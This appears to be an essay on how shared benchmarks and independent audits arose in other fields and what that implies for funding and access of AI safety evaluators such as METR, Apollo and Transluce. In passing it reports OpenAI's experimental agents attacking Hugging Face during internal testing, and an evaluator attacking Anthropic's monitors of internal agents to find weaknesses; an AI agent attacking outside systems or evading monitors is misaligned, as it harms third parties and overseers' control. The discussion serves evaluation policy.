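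Mathematics now offers a way around this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652 on a public website. Anyone can read the problems, but there were no solutions to leak, and a computer program checks every proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other AIs solved none.

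A sponsor would gain much less from early access to a test like this. But safety researchers can rarely build one, because they have software that can check a proof but none that can check whether a model is lying.

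## How other fields got shared tests that made participants look bad

Speech researchers, search companies, database vendors and carmakers have all faced shared tests on which some of them did badly, and most of them hadn't asked for the tests.

### Speech recognition: no test, no money

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking work on speech recognition. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, so nobody learned anything from them. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and people took him seriously.

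In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of one of the field's pioneers, Liberman calls the letter's effect devastating. For about a decade, most American companies and universities either avoided speech recognition or kept to narrow problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. The US defence research agency, DARPA, still ran a speech programme in the early 1970s, but then funded no more for about ten years.

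When Charles Wayne started a new DARPA speech programme in 1986, he had to persuade sceptics that it wouldn't waste money the way Pierce had described. He gave every group the same task, training data and test. The government's standards institute, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did the scoring.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

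(S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with a different word, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the speaker actually said. If someone says "send the report by Friday" and the system writes "send report by next Friday", it has left out one word and added another, so its error rate is 2/5, or 40%. Because the rate comes from counting words, a group with a high one would have had difficulty blaming the judges.

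Researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. They went along because DARPA was paying, and they later found advantages. A newcomer could get a well-defined problem and the data to work on it. Some groups even joined without DARPA's money. Small improvements added up over the years, and Wayne could show them to his superiors to justify more funding. This probably made a bad score easier to bear, since a group that came last one year could still show progress the next.

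IBM had a more practical reason to share. Fred Jelinek's group there had been comparing algorithms on fixed test sets since the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s he began looking for ways to split the cost of dictionaries and other expensive data. In 1989 IBM gave researchers its matched English and French records of the Canadian parliament, which it had used in its own machine translation work.

Liberman's university distributes much of the data for tests like these, so he has some stake in the story. Faster computers would have improved speech recognition even without a shared test. But the groups clearly accepted the tests because their funding required it.

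### Text search: making a bad score cheap

In the 1980s, search companies had a good excuse for ignoring academic research. Nobody had shown that the new statistical methods worked on large collections of documents, and the largest collection that researchers commonly used had only about 12,000. The commercial search service DIALOG turned down one leading researcher's methods for this reason.

Researchers had known how to fix this since 1975, when Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a much larger test collection. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that the project never happened because nobody funded it. The cost alone was enough to delay a shared test for well over a decade, whether or not anyone feared the result.

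The money eventually came from DARPA. Around 1990, Wayne asked Donna Harman of NIST to build a large collection for another of his programmes. She suggested letting everyone use it and holding a workshop to compare results. About 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1992, and searched roughly 750,000 documents.

To score a search system, NIST needed to know which documents were relevant to each query. If an assessor took 30 seconds per document, reading all 750,000 for a single query would take 6,250 hours, or about three years of full-time work. TREC instead used a method called pooling, which Spärck Jones had proposed:

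1. Each system ranks the documents it considers most relevant to the query.
2. Organisers combine the top 100 from every system and remove duplicates.
3. Assessors read only the documents in this pool and decide which are relevant.

With 25 systems, the pool contains at most 2,500 documents, which would take about 21 hours to read. NIST can then calculate each system's precision (the share of its retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of all known relevant documents that it retrieved).

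Pooling can be unfair to an unusual system that wasn't part of the pool. Suppose such a system retrieves 20 documents. Assessors have marked 12 of them as relevant and never read the other eight. If unread documents count as irrelevant, the system's precision is 60%, even if all eight are relevant. This gives a group with an unusual method a good reason to enter, because assessors will then read what its system finds.

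TREC also protects participants from each other's marketing by requiring every organisation to sign an agreement that bans press releases to national media and advertisements based on the results. Participants can't compare themselves with another named team on an individual test. They may mention their results in brochures if the claims are accurate and refer readers to the full proceedings. The organisers can exclude anyone who breaks these rules. They say the rules exist partly because misleading publicity "could discourage participation in future conferences".

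A poor score also doesn't have to reflect on a company's product. TREC says it isn't a venue for product tests, and companies may enter a research prototype or deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another. According to Rowe and colleagues, participants discussed specific failures openly, which was uncommon even among academics. But a customer choosing a search product can't learn much from the results.

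Rowe and colleagues estimated that TREC returned $3.35 for every dollar spent on it up to 2009, counting only the benefits that survey respondents reported, or $5.07 if those benefits are extended to similar organisations that didn't respond. Discounted to 1991, the benefits came to $53.3 million or $80.7 million, against costs of $15.9 million.

The figures are less reliable than they look, because the team got them by asking researchers what TREC was worth to them. Of the 93 American respondents, 91 had used its test collections, so the survey mostly reached people who had found TREC useful. NIST also commissioned the study. Still, the programme's costs would exceed its benefits only if respondents had exaggerated its value more than threefold, and neither estimate counts benefits to people who use search engines.

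The study does make a separate, much weaker claim about those people. It says TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of web searching between 1999 and 2009. This depends on respondents' guess that TREC was responsible for 32% of the improvement in web search. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told the team that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections hadn't kept up with the size of the web.

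TREC cost its sponsors about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. A single large AI developer or government could easily pay for something similar, so the cost is not much of an obstacle today.

### Face recognition: naming the vendors

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers choose whether to submit their software. NIST runs it on photographs they haven't seen and publishes the error rates under their names.

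In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white, though some showed much smaller differences. Developers kept entering NIST's tests afterward. Government agencies buy a lot of face recognition software, and a vendor with no NIST score looks worse to them than one with a mediocre score.

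Entry was voluntary, and Amazon hadn't submitted its Rekognition service, saying that NIST's way of testing didn't suit a cloud service. Most leading AI models are also cloud services, so a tester that insisted on running them on its own computers would have few to test.

### Databases: the professor and the chief executive

The first widely used database benchmark began in 1981, when David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin wanted to measure the speed of their own experimental database machine, DIRECT. They filled tables with artificial data so that they could write queries that returned exactly 1% or 10% of the rows. Then they wrote 32 queries to test basic operations, such as combining two tables or deleting a row, and ran them on both DIRECT and commercial products. In 1983 they published the results and named the products.

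In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, DeWitt thinks the test would have been dismissed as "an academic curiosity" without those names. Vendors started publishing new figures with each release, which forced their rivals to do the same. This is close to the unravelling that economists predict, because customers had come to expect a number. Vendors also fixed the faults the test exposed, and the large differences between products gradually disappeared.

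DeWitt's group then worked on tests with several simultaneous users, which he considers more scientific. After the trouble over the first benchmark, they avoided comparing products and measured only one system, so vendors ignored the results. "In retrospect, being gun shy was a mistake," he writes. He also suspects that these tests failed because they didn't reduce each product to a single number, unlike a more popular but much narrower rival.

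The trouble had come from companies that did badly. DeWitt's chapter mentions only an unnamed chief executive who repeatedly complained to the head of his department. DeWitt gave more detail in an interview for *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002). Oracle's database had been very slow, and he recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university refused. Cube reports that Michael Stonebraker, an academic who co-created the Ingres database, also called DeWitt to complain, though the two stayed friends.

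### Licences that forbid publishing test results

DeWitt told Dyck that database companies soon added a clause to their licences forbidding customers to publish performance figures, though IBM did not. The industry calls this a DeWitt clause. In *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, danluu treats parts of the story as hearsay, including Ellison's demand and a later ban on hiring Wisconsin graduates. He reports, however, that Oracle still forbids benchmarking.

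Such a clause is stronger evidence of fear than a missing test, because a company has no need to ban the results of a test that nobody can build. Vendors have one fair defence, which is that a competitor can tune its own product carefully, leave theirs on poor settings and publish the comparison.

Amazon instead dealt with this problem through its cloud terms, quoted in *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020). If a customer publishes a benchmark of Amazon's services, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish the results, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in the customer's own terms. A rival with a DeWitt clause would therefore lose its protection by publishing such a benchmark.

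Some companies have since dropped the clause. Databricks (2021) announced that it was doing so, and Snowflake made a similar change soon afterwards. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that his company, PlanetScale, used to have such a clause and that many cloud vendors restrict comparisons.

DeWitt clauses have also reached AI. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover its AI coding tools, bar customers from "publicly publish[ing] benchmarks or performance information about the Services". A company could test Cognition's coding agent against a rival's before choosing one, but couldn't publish the results. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026) records almost the same words in the May 2026 terms of Luma AI, which generates video.

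An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses went further and banned the use of tools "to probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any xAI Services", which, read literally, covers even a private test. The ban appeared in a list mostly about breaking into computers, so the company's lawyers may have been thinking of security. An xAI customer agreement contained the same ban. The general restrictions in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the October agreement that now covers Grok, omit the ban and refer customers to a separate acceptable use policy.

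It's unclear how much these clauses matter. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) questions whether AI companies' terms have much effect in practice, since people regularly break them. Outsiders constantly publish scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Gray Swan published a very bad score for Grok in December.

The clauses could do more harm where a product has few users. If a startup sells a content filter to 20 companies under a contract like Cognition's, those companies may be the only outsiders who know how well it works, and none of them can share what they know. A university would also probably want legal advice before publishing, even if the startup would never sue. An explicit right to publish would remove the worry about a lawsuit.

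### A council of the companies it ranked

While the Wisconsin benchmark was causing resentment, computer makers were also advertising their speed on TP1, a test based on cash machine withdrawals. TP1 left out the network and the people using the machines, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised its use. In 1985 Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required 95% of transactions to finish within a second and companies to report the full cost of their systems, including five years of maintenance. Companies were soon claiming impressive DebitCredit results, often after deleting the requirements that slowed their systems down.

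In August 1988 Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), an official history, they agreed because they were frustrated that competitors' dubious claims were ruining everyone's credibility. An honest company gained little from a good score if customers assumed it had cheated.

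Each company paid for its own tests, which could cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and had to publish a full report on how it got the result. Rivals read these reports closely and complained. The council set up a board to investigate complaints, and all the members then voted on whether to strike out the result. In 1991 it also adopted rules on advertising, and it has fined companies for serious violations.

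This gave companies a strong incentive to catch each other cheating, but it also let them shape the test. Some members that sold servers or database software wanted a version without the network and users, much like TP1. Others objected that this version would make machines look faster and cheaper than they were, but the council published it in 1990. Customers and analysts never accepted it as fully as the main test.

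A worse problem emerged in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise its score. Standish said ordinary customers wouldn't use the feature. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and Shanley concedes that Oracle had a point, because the rules didn't mention such features. The council never decided whether Oracle had done anything wrong.

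The TPC changed its rules instead. From June 1994 it banned any feature designed mainly to improve a benchmark result without helping real customers. It also required a certified auditor to approve each result before publication. Oracle chose not to test its feature against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October. The TPC traces the idea of an independent audit to one of Gray's earlier benchmarks, so its members had known about the safeguard for years before they adopted it in response to a scandal.

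The scores also call for some caution. The best result on the council's first benchmark rose from 33 transactions per second in 1990 to 3,692 about four years later, a 111-fold increase. Shanley attributes this partly to better hardware and to faults that vendors found through the test. But the first results were also far below what those machines could do, and companies learned how to score well on the test.

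AI developers also tailor their entries to tests. Meta, for example, entered a customised version of Llama 4 on Arena. The council's rules would have barred that entry, because they had always required companies to test software that customers could buy. The 1994 rule would be harder to apply to AI. Training a model on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark may make it better at both the benchmark and real work, and an auditor would struggle to separate one improvement from the other.

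### Crash tests: buying the car

For much of the twentieth century, Americans treated road deaths as a problem of bad driving, and responded with driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Weidinger and colleagues describe how attention later moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash. Campaigning by Ralph Nader and others led to a safety law in 1966 and a federal agency to enforce it. The agency has estimated that vehicle safety improvements saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. That figure includes lives saved by seat belts and other equipment, so it doesn't measure how much published crash tests contributed.

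A legal minimum doesn't help a buyer choose between two cars that both meet it. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began rating cars in a harder crash test, where only part of the front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Insurers pay many of the bills when people get hurt, so they gain from exposing unsafe cars. The institute buys cars from dealers, so it doesn't need the makers' permission.

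Europe's equivalent, Euro NCAP, published its first results in February 1997 with support from governments and motoring organisations. The Rover 100, a small British car, got one star for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car would ever get four stars. Volvo's S40 got four stars five months after the first results. Nobody can redesign a car in five months, so four stars must already have been within reach of a good design. In 2001 a Renault became the first car to get five.

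Good scores can also mean that carmakers have learned to pass one particular crash test. In 2012 the American insurers introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits the barrier. The first 11 luxury and near-luxury models they tried had done well in the older test, but only three did acceptably or better in the new one. The insurers could surprise the industry because carmakers had no vote on the test.

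### Which of these conditions AI safety has

| Test | Who wanted it? | Who paid? | Why did participants put up with bad scores? | Did the tester need their cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | DARPA | DARPA | They needed the funding | Yes |
| TREC | NIST and DARPA | Mostly government | Bad scores did little harm, and they got useful data | Yes |
| Face recognition | Government | Government | Buyers looked at the scores | Yes |
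| Wisconsin benchmark | Academics | The academics' project | They couldn't prevent it, until they changed their licences | No |
| TPC | An analyst and frustrated vendors | Vendors | Customers expected a score | Yes |
| Crash tests | Insurers, governments and motoring groups | The same groups | They couldn't prevent it | No |

DeWitt found that a benchmark has no effect unless it names companies, while TREC restricted comparisons to keep people participating. Both were probably right. A tester who can buy the products can name the worst one and ignore the complaints. But if the tester needs companies to hand something over, it has to make sure a bad result does them little harm, or have the backing of a customer or funder who insists on a score.

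AI models sold to the public are like cars in this respect. Anyone with enough money can test them and put all the main developers in the same table, and a developer that dislikes its position can't withdraw. Many such tables already exist. The customer pressure that made the Rover 100 unsellable is weaker in AI, since customers may care little about dangers that fall mostly on other people. AI also has no close equivalent of the car insurer, a large business that loses money whenever someone else's product causes harm.

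Safety methods are more like search software in 1990, because many are still research prototypes that outsiders can't test without help. TREC's rules would suit them well. A group working on lie detection might be more willing to enter a shared test if rivals couldn't use its score in advertisements, and if it received labelled data that it couldn't afford to collect. Public tests such as AxBench and AuditBench already provide some of that data. But researchers run those tests themselves, instead of sending their systems' answers to someone else for scoring as TREC participants do, so a group that gets a bad result can keep it quiet.

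A funder could apply the kind of pressure DARPA did by making a common test a condition of its grants. That would work on university teams and small nonprofits, which depend on grants, but not on OpenAI or Google, which can do without them.

AI already has organizations that could host shared tests, including NIST, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the industry consortium MLCommons, which grades chatbots on safety with a benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons's publicity rules are closer to the TPC's than to TREC's. A company may advertise its grade if it gives details such as the date it looked up the result, and the example in the rules is an imaginary chatbot graded "Very Good". Rules like these attract companies that expect to do well, but they give a company that expects a bad grade little reason to take part.

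The older fields also had an easier job deciding what counted as failure. A carmaker could argue that a crash test was too severe, but couldn't dispute that the dummy's head had hit the steering wheel. TREC's assessors had to judge which documents were relevant, and researchers accepted this because the same judgements applied to everyone. It is less certain that this would satisfy people whose lie detectors scored badly in a shared test, since they could argue that the model in the test had never really lied.

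## Paying and choosing testers who can report bad results

American insurers could embarrass carmakers because they had their own money and could buy the cars. The fourth premise of the incentive argument is that outside testers of AI lack the money, access or permission to do the same. Money is the easiest of the three to look up.

### Who pays for AI safety tests

The table lists the main funders around 2025 and 2026, with the sums they have made public. The last column is a guess based on each funder's interests. It doesn't mean the funder has ever turned down such a test.

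| Funder | Published sums | What it may find awkward to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, a grant maker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy | A $40 million call for technical safety research in 2025, plus a call for better capability tests with grants of $200,000 to $5 million | Tests that hurt a company its main donor invested in |
| Schmidt Sciences, a research charity | $10 million for 27 safety projects in February 2025 | Years of upkeep that produce no new research |
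| Britain's AI Security Institute | £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute; £27 million, with partners, for its Alignment Project by February 2026 | Tests that upset developers who give it early access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | Harsh reports on American developers |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | More than $10 million, from large developers and philanthropists | Tests on which one member looks much worse than the others |
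| Developers' own grants | $7.5 million from OpenAI to the Alignment Project | Tests of safety methods the developer relies on |
| MLCommons | Membership fees | Grades that would drive members away |

These sums cover different periods and partly overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. They are also small next to what one developer now plans to spend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asks donors for about $5 million for each of the evaluator's main lines of work in 2026, roughly one-fortieth of Anthropic's annual share.

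There is plenty of money for evaluation, but the largest sum comes from Anthropic, whose own models are tested, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership announced in December 2025, so a damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

Philanthropies that fund safety research look more independent than developers because they don't sell models, but some of their backers have invested in a developer. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn among the investors. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The three investors may have sold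 or given away their shares since then. An investment also doesn't necessarily silence a donor. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on all the leading developers.

The American government centre has a different problem, which is that the Commerce Department wants it both to test models for security risks and to defend American companies against foreign regulation. In September 2025 it published a long list of shortcomings in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That report served both purposes, but a similar one on OpenAI would serve only the security testing.

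METR has tried to avoid these conflicts by taking no funding from AI companies. It also can't accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, people who work at the leading ones. It relies on donations, and its supporters include foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

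The policy still leaves some connections. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, and it receives some donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Companies also give METR a large amount of free access to their models. A developer that disliked a report couldn't stop METR from paying its staff, but could make the next test much harder to run.

### The Gujarat experiment

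The best evidence on how to pay testers comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to follow new rules and left the rest under the old system. Each of the 233 plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians later repeated a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

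Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they were false.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up.

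A simple formula shows why these changes work together. Let *V* be what a client is worth to the auditor and *p* the chance that an honest bad report loses that client. Let *r* be the chance of a recheck and *L* what the auditor loses if a recheck exposes a lie. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when:

r·L > p·V

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client is worth $100,000 to an auditor, an honest report has a 50% chance of losing that client, and getting caught in a false report costs the auditor $300,000. The auditor then earns more by reporting honestly only if the regulator rechecks more than one reading in six. If the regulator assigns auditors and pays them from a common pool, an honest report no longer risks losing the client, and even rare rechecks are enough.

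The formula leaves out the temptation for an auditor to save money by making up a number instead of taking the measurement. Rechecks remove that temptation, but random assignment doesn't. Because the experiment mainly tested the changes as a package, it can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

### What an AI version would need

An AI version could start with a fund that all the large developers pay into. An independent body would use it to pay evaluators and decide who tests whom. If Anthropic's expected $200 million a year went into such a fund, Anthropic would still pay for tests of its own models, but it couldn't reward a friendly tester or drop a harsh one.

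Random assignment helps only if there are enough qualified evaluators, as there were in Gujarat, which had an established auditing trade. If only three organisations can assess a leading developer's monitoring system, the developer has a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite, and all three will expect to work with that developer again soon.

Rechecking results would also be harder than in chimney testing, where a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. A second AI evaluator needs the same model version, supporting software and computing budget. Without those, two honest testers' results can differ as widely as OpenAI's and Epoch AI's did for o3's mathematics score. The developer would have to preserve the tested version and give the second evaluator access to it.

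Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove true or false, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If Cotra is right, an auditor with perfect incentives could still honestly report that a model passed a test that doesn't measure much.

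Some tests could use the Gujarat method now. A common fund could pay two randomly chosen evaluators to run the same jailbreak tests on every public model, without asking developers for permission. It couldn't do this for methods that run entirely inside a company, such as systems that monitor its AI agents.

### Testers inside the company

Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, are meant to fill that gap. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has a stake in the argument.

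METR tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Such unflattering tests of safety methods are otherwise scarce, and this one needed one person and Anthropic's permission.

A second assessment, after the Hugging Face attack, showed how much the details of that permission matter. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

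Both companies then promised more. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, but gives them less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a developer they assess.

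OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access as well. But the pilot OpenAI announced in November looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. The table compares three of the arrangements, using Apollo's and Transluce's own descriptions for the two at OpenAI.

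| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Chosen models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Narrow ones, which Anthropic can require | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
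| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing staff said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The last of these limits could hide the most important results. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a model can do harm before it goes on sale. If Transluce finds something similar in an internal model, it can't tell the public. It can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report.

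Transluce did win one useful right, which is to ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to publish each request, OpenAI's answer and how the answer affected Transluce's conclusions. Readers can then hold a refusal against OpenAI, whereas with an ordinary private test they wouldn't know that anyone had asked. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

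Transluce also declined payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see a company's secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

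Goodfire's arrangement is less like an audit. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A startup has less reason to publish damaging results about a possible buyer, though the reported refusal of that much money suggests Goodfire isn't desperate to sell. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments overall, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them, but he doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise.

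### What METR found and what it had to leave out

METR's review of Anthropic in October shows what an outside evaluator can achieve even under unfavourable terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. It reasoned that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would probably have come to light, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

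Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mostly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters more as models improve, because limited ability won't keep the risk low for long.

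The reviewers had read a private version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and still can't tell by how much.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company but didn't change their conclusions. They describe the review as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's report and had none of the access the company announced that month.

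Although METR got much more access when it next studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, readers saw less of the evidence. METR freely shared its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

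These two cases suggest that the right to redact can matter more in practice than the right to veto. The comparison isn't quite fair, because evidence about faster research is more useful to Anthropic's rivals than criticism of its monitoring. Outsiders also wouldn't know about a review that Anthropic had vetoed, so we can't tell from the published reviews how often a veto discourages criticism.

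In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied that the missing information could speed up other developers and that the company would not give it to the committee. White (2026) accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

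Anthropic's explanation is plausible. METR had found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and any rival would like to know how. But outsiders can't check the explanation without seeing the redacted text. Anthropic could address this by letting a second evaluator or a government institute read the full report and say whether each redaction was necessary.

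One detail that became public shows why a private reader is useful. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report was less certain. It put the figure just below two and said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. If that figure is right, Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have told the public more.

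METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold the company had set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A developer that evaluates its own models will tend to decide borderline cases in its own favour, and here an outsider with access could at least report that the case was borderline.

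### How independent the testers are

Some critics think these arrangements improve a developer's reputation more than they improve safety. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law gives bank supervisors their access, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings.

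Gyges also points out that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Refusing a company's money doesn't remove this conflict, because a tester may be as reluctant to embarrass a friend as to lose a client.

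In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has admitted that it needs to stay on good terms with these companies, and according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this need affected the study's design, which let companies drop out without public notice. That probably made it easier to get four rivals to take part. But a company unhappy with its results could have left, and readers could not have told it apart from one that never joined.

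Developers can also weaken a test without changing the report, by limiting access to the model. Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single connection to a new model, with a cap on usage, and so can't run large tests before release. A tester with such limited access may honestly report finding no danger. Readers can interpret that result properly only if the tester also reports how much time it had and how many attempts it could make.

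METR's record is the best evidence against the critics' idea that it must flatter Anthropic to survive. Reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk from automated research was very low (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic still announced much wider access for METR in October, and the reviews METR published over the following weeks were critical too. But Anthropic had publicly promised to host evaluators and would have looked bad if it had dropped the best-known one for being harsh.

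Gyges is more convincing about authority. METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but Anthropic was free to carry on as before. In Gujarat, the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, which is probably why honest reports led to cleaner air. Honest reports on AI may change much less if nobody has to act on them.

There are also few people who could replace METR. It has a few dozen staff, and it works inside Anthropic, has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, advises the European AI Office and partners with Britain's institute. People who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked at the companies that build them, or know people who do. A large consulting firm may have fewer personal ties to the industry, but it may have a sales partnership with the developer. A government that wanted testers with neither kind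 of tie would probably have to train them, which would take years.

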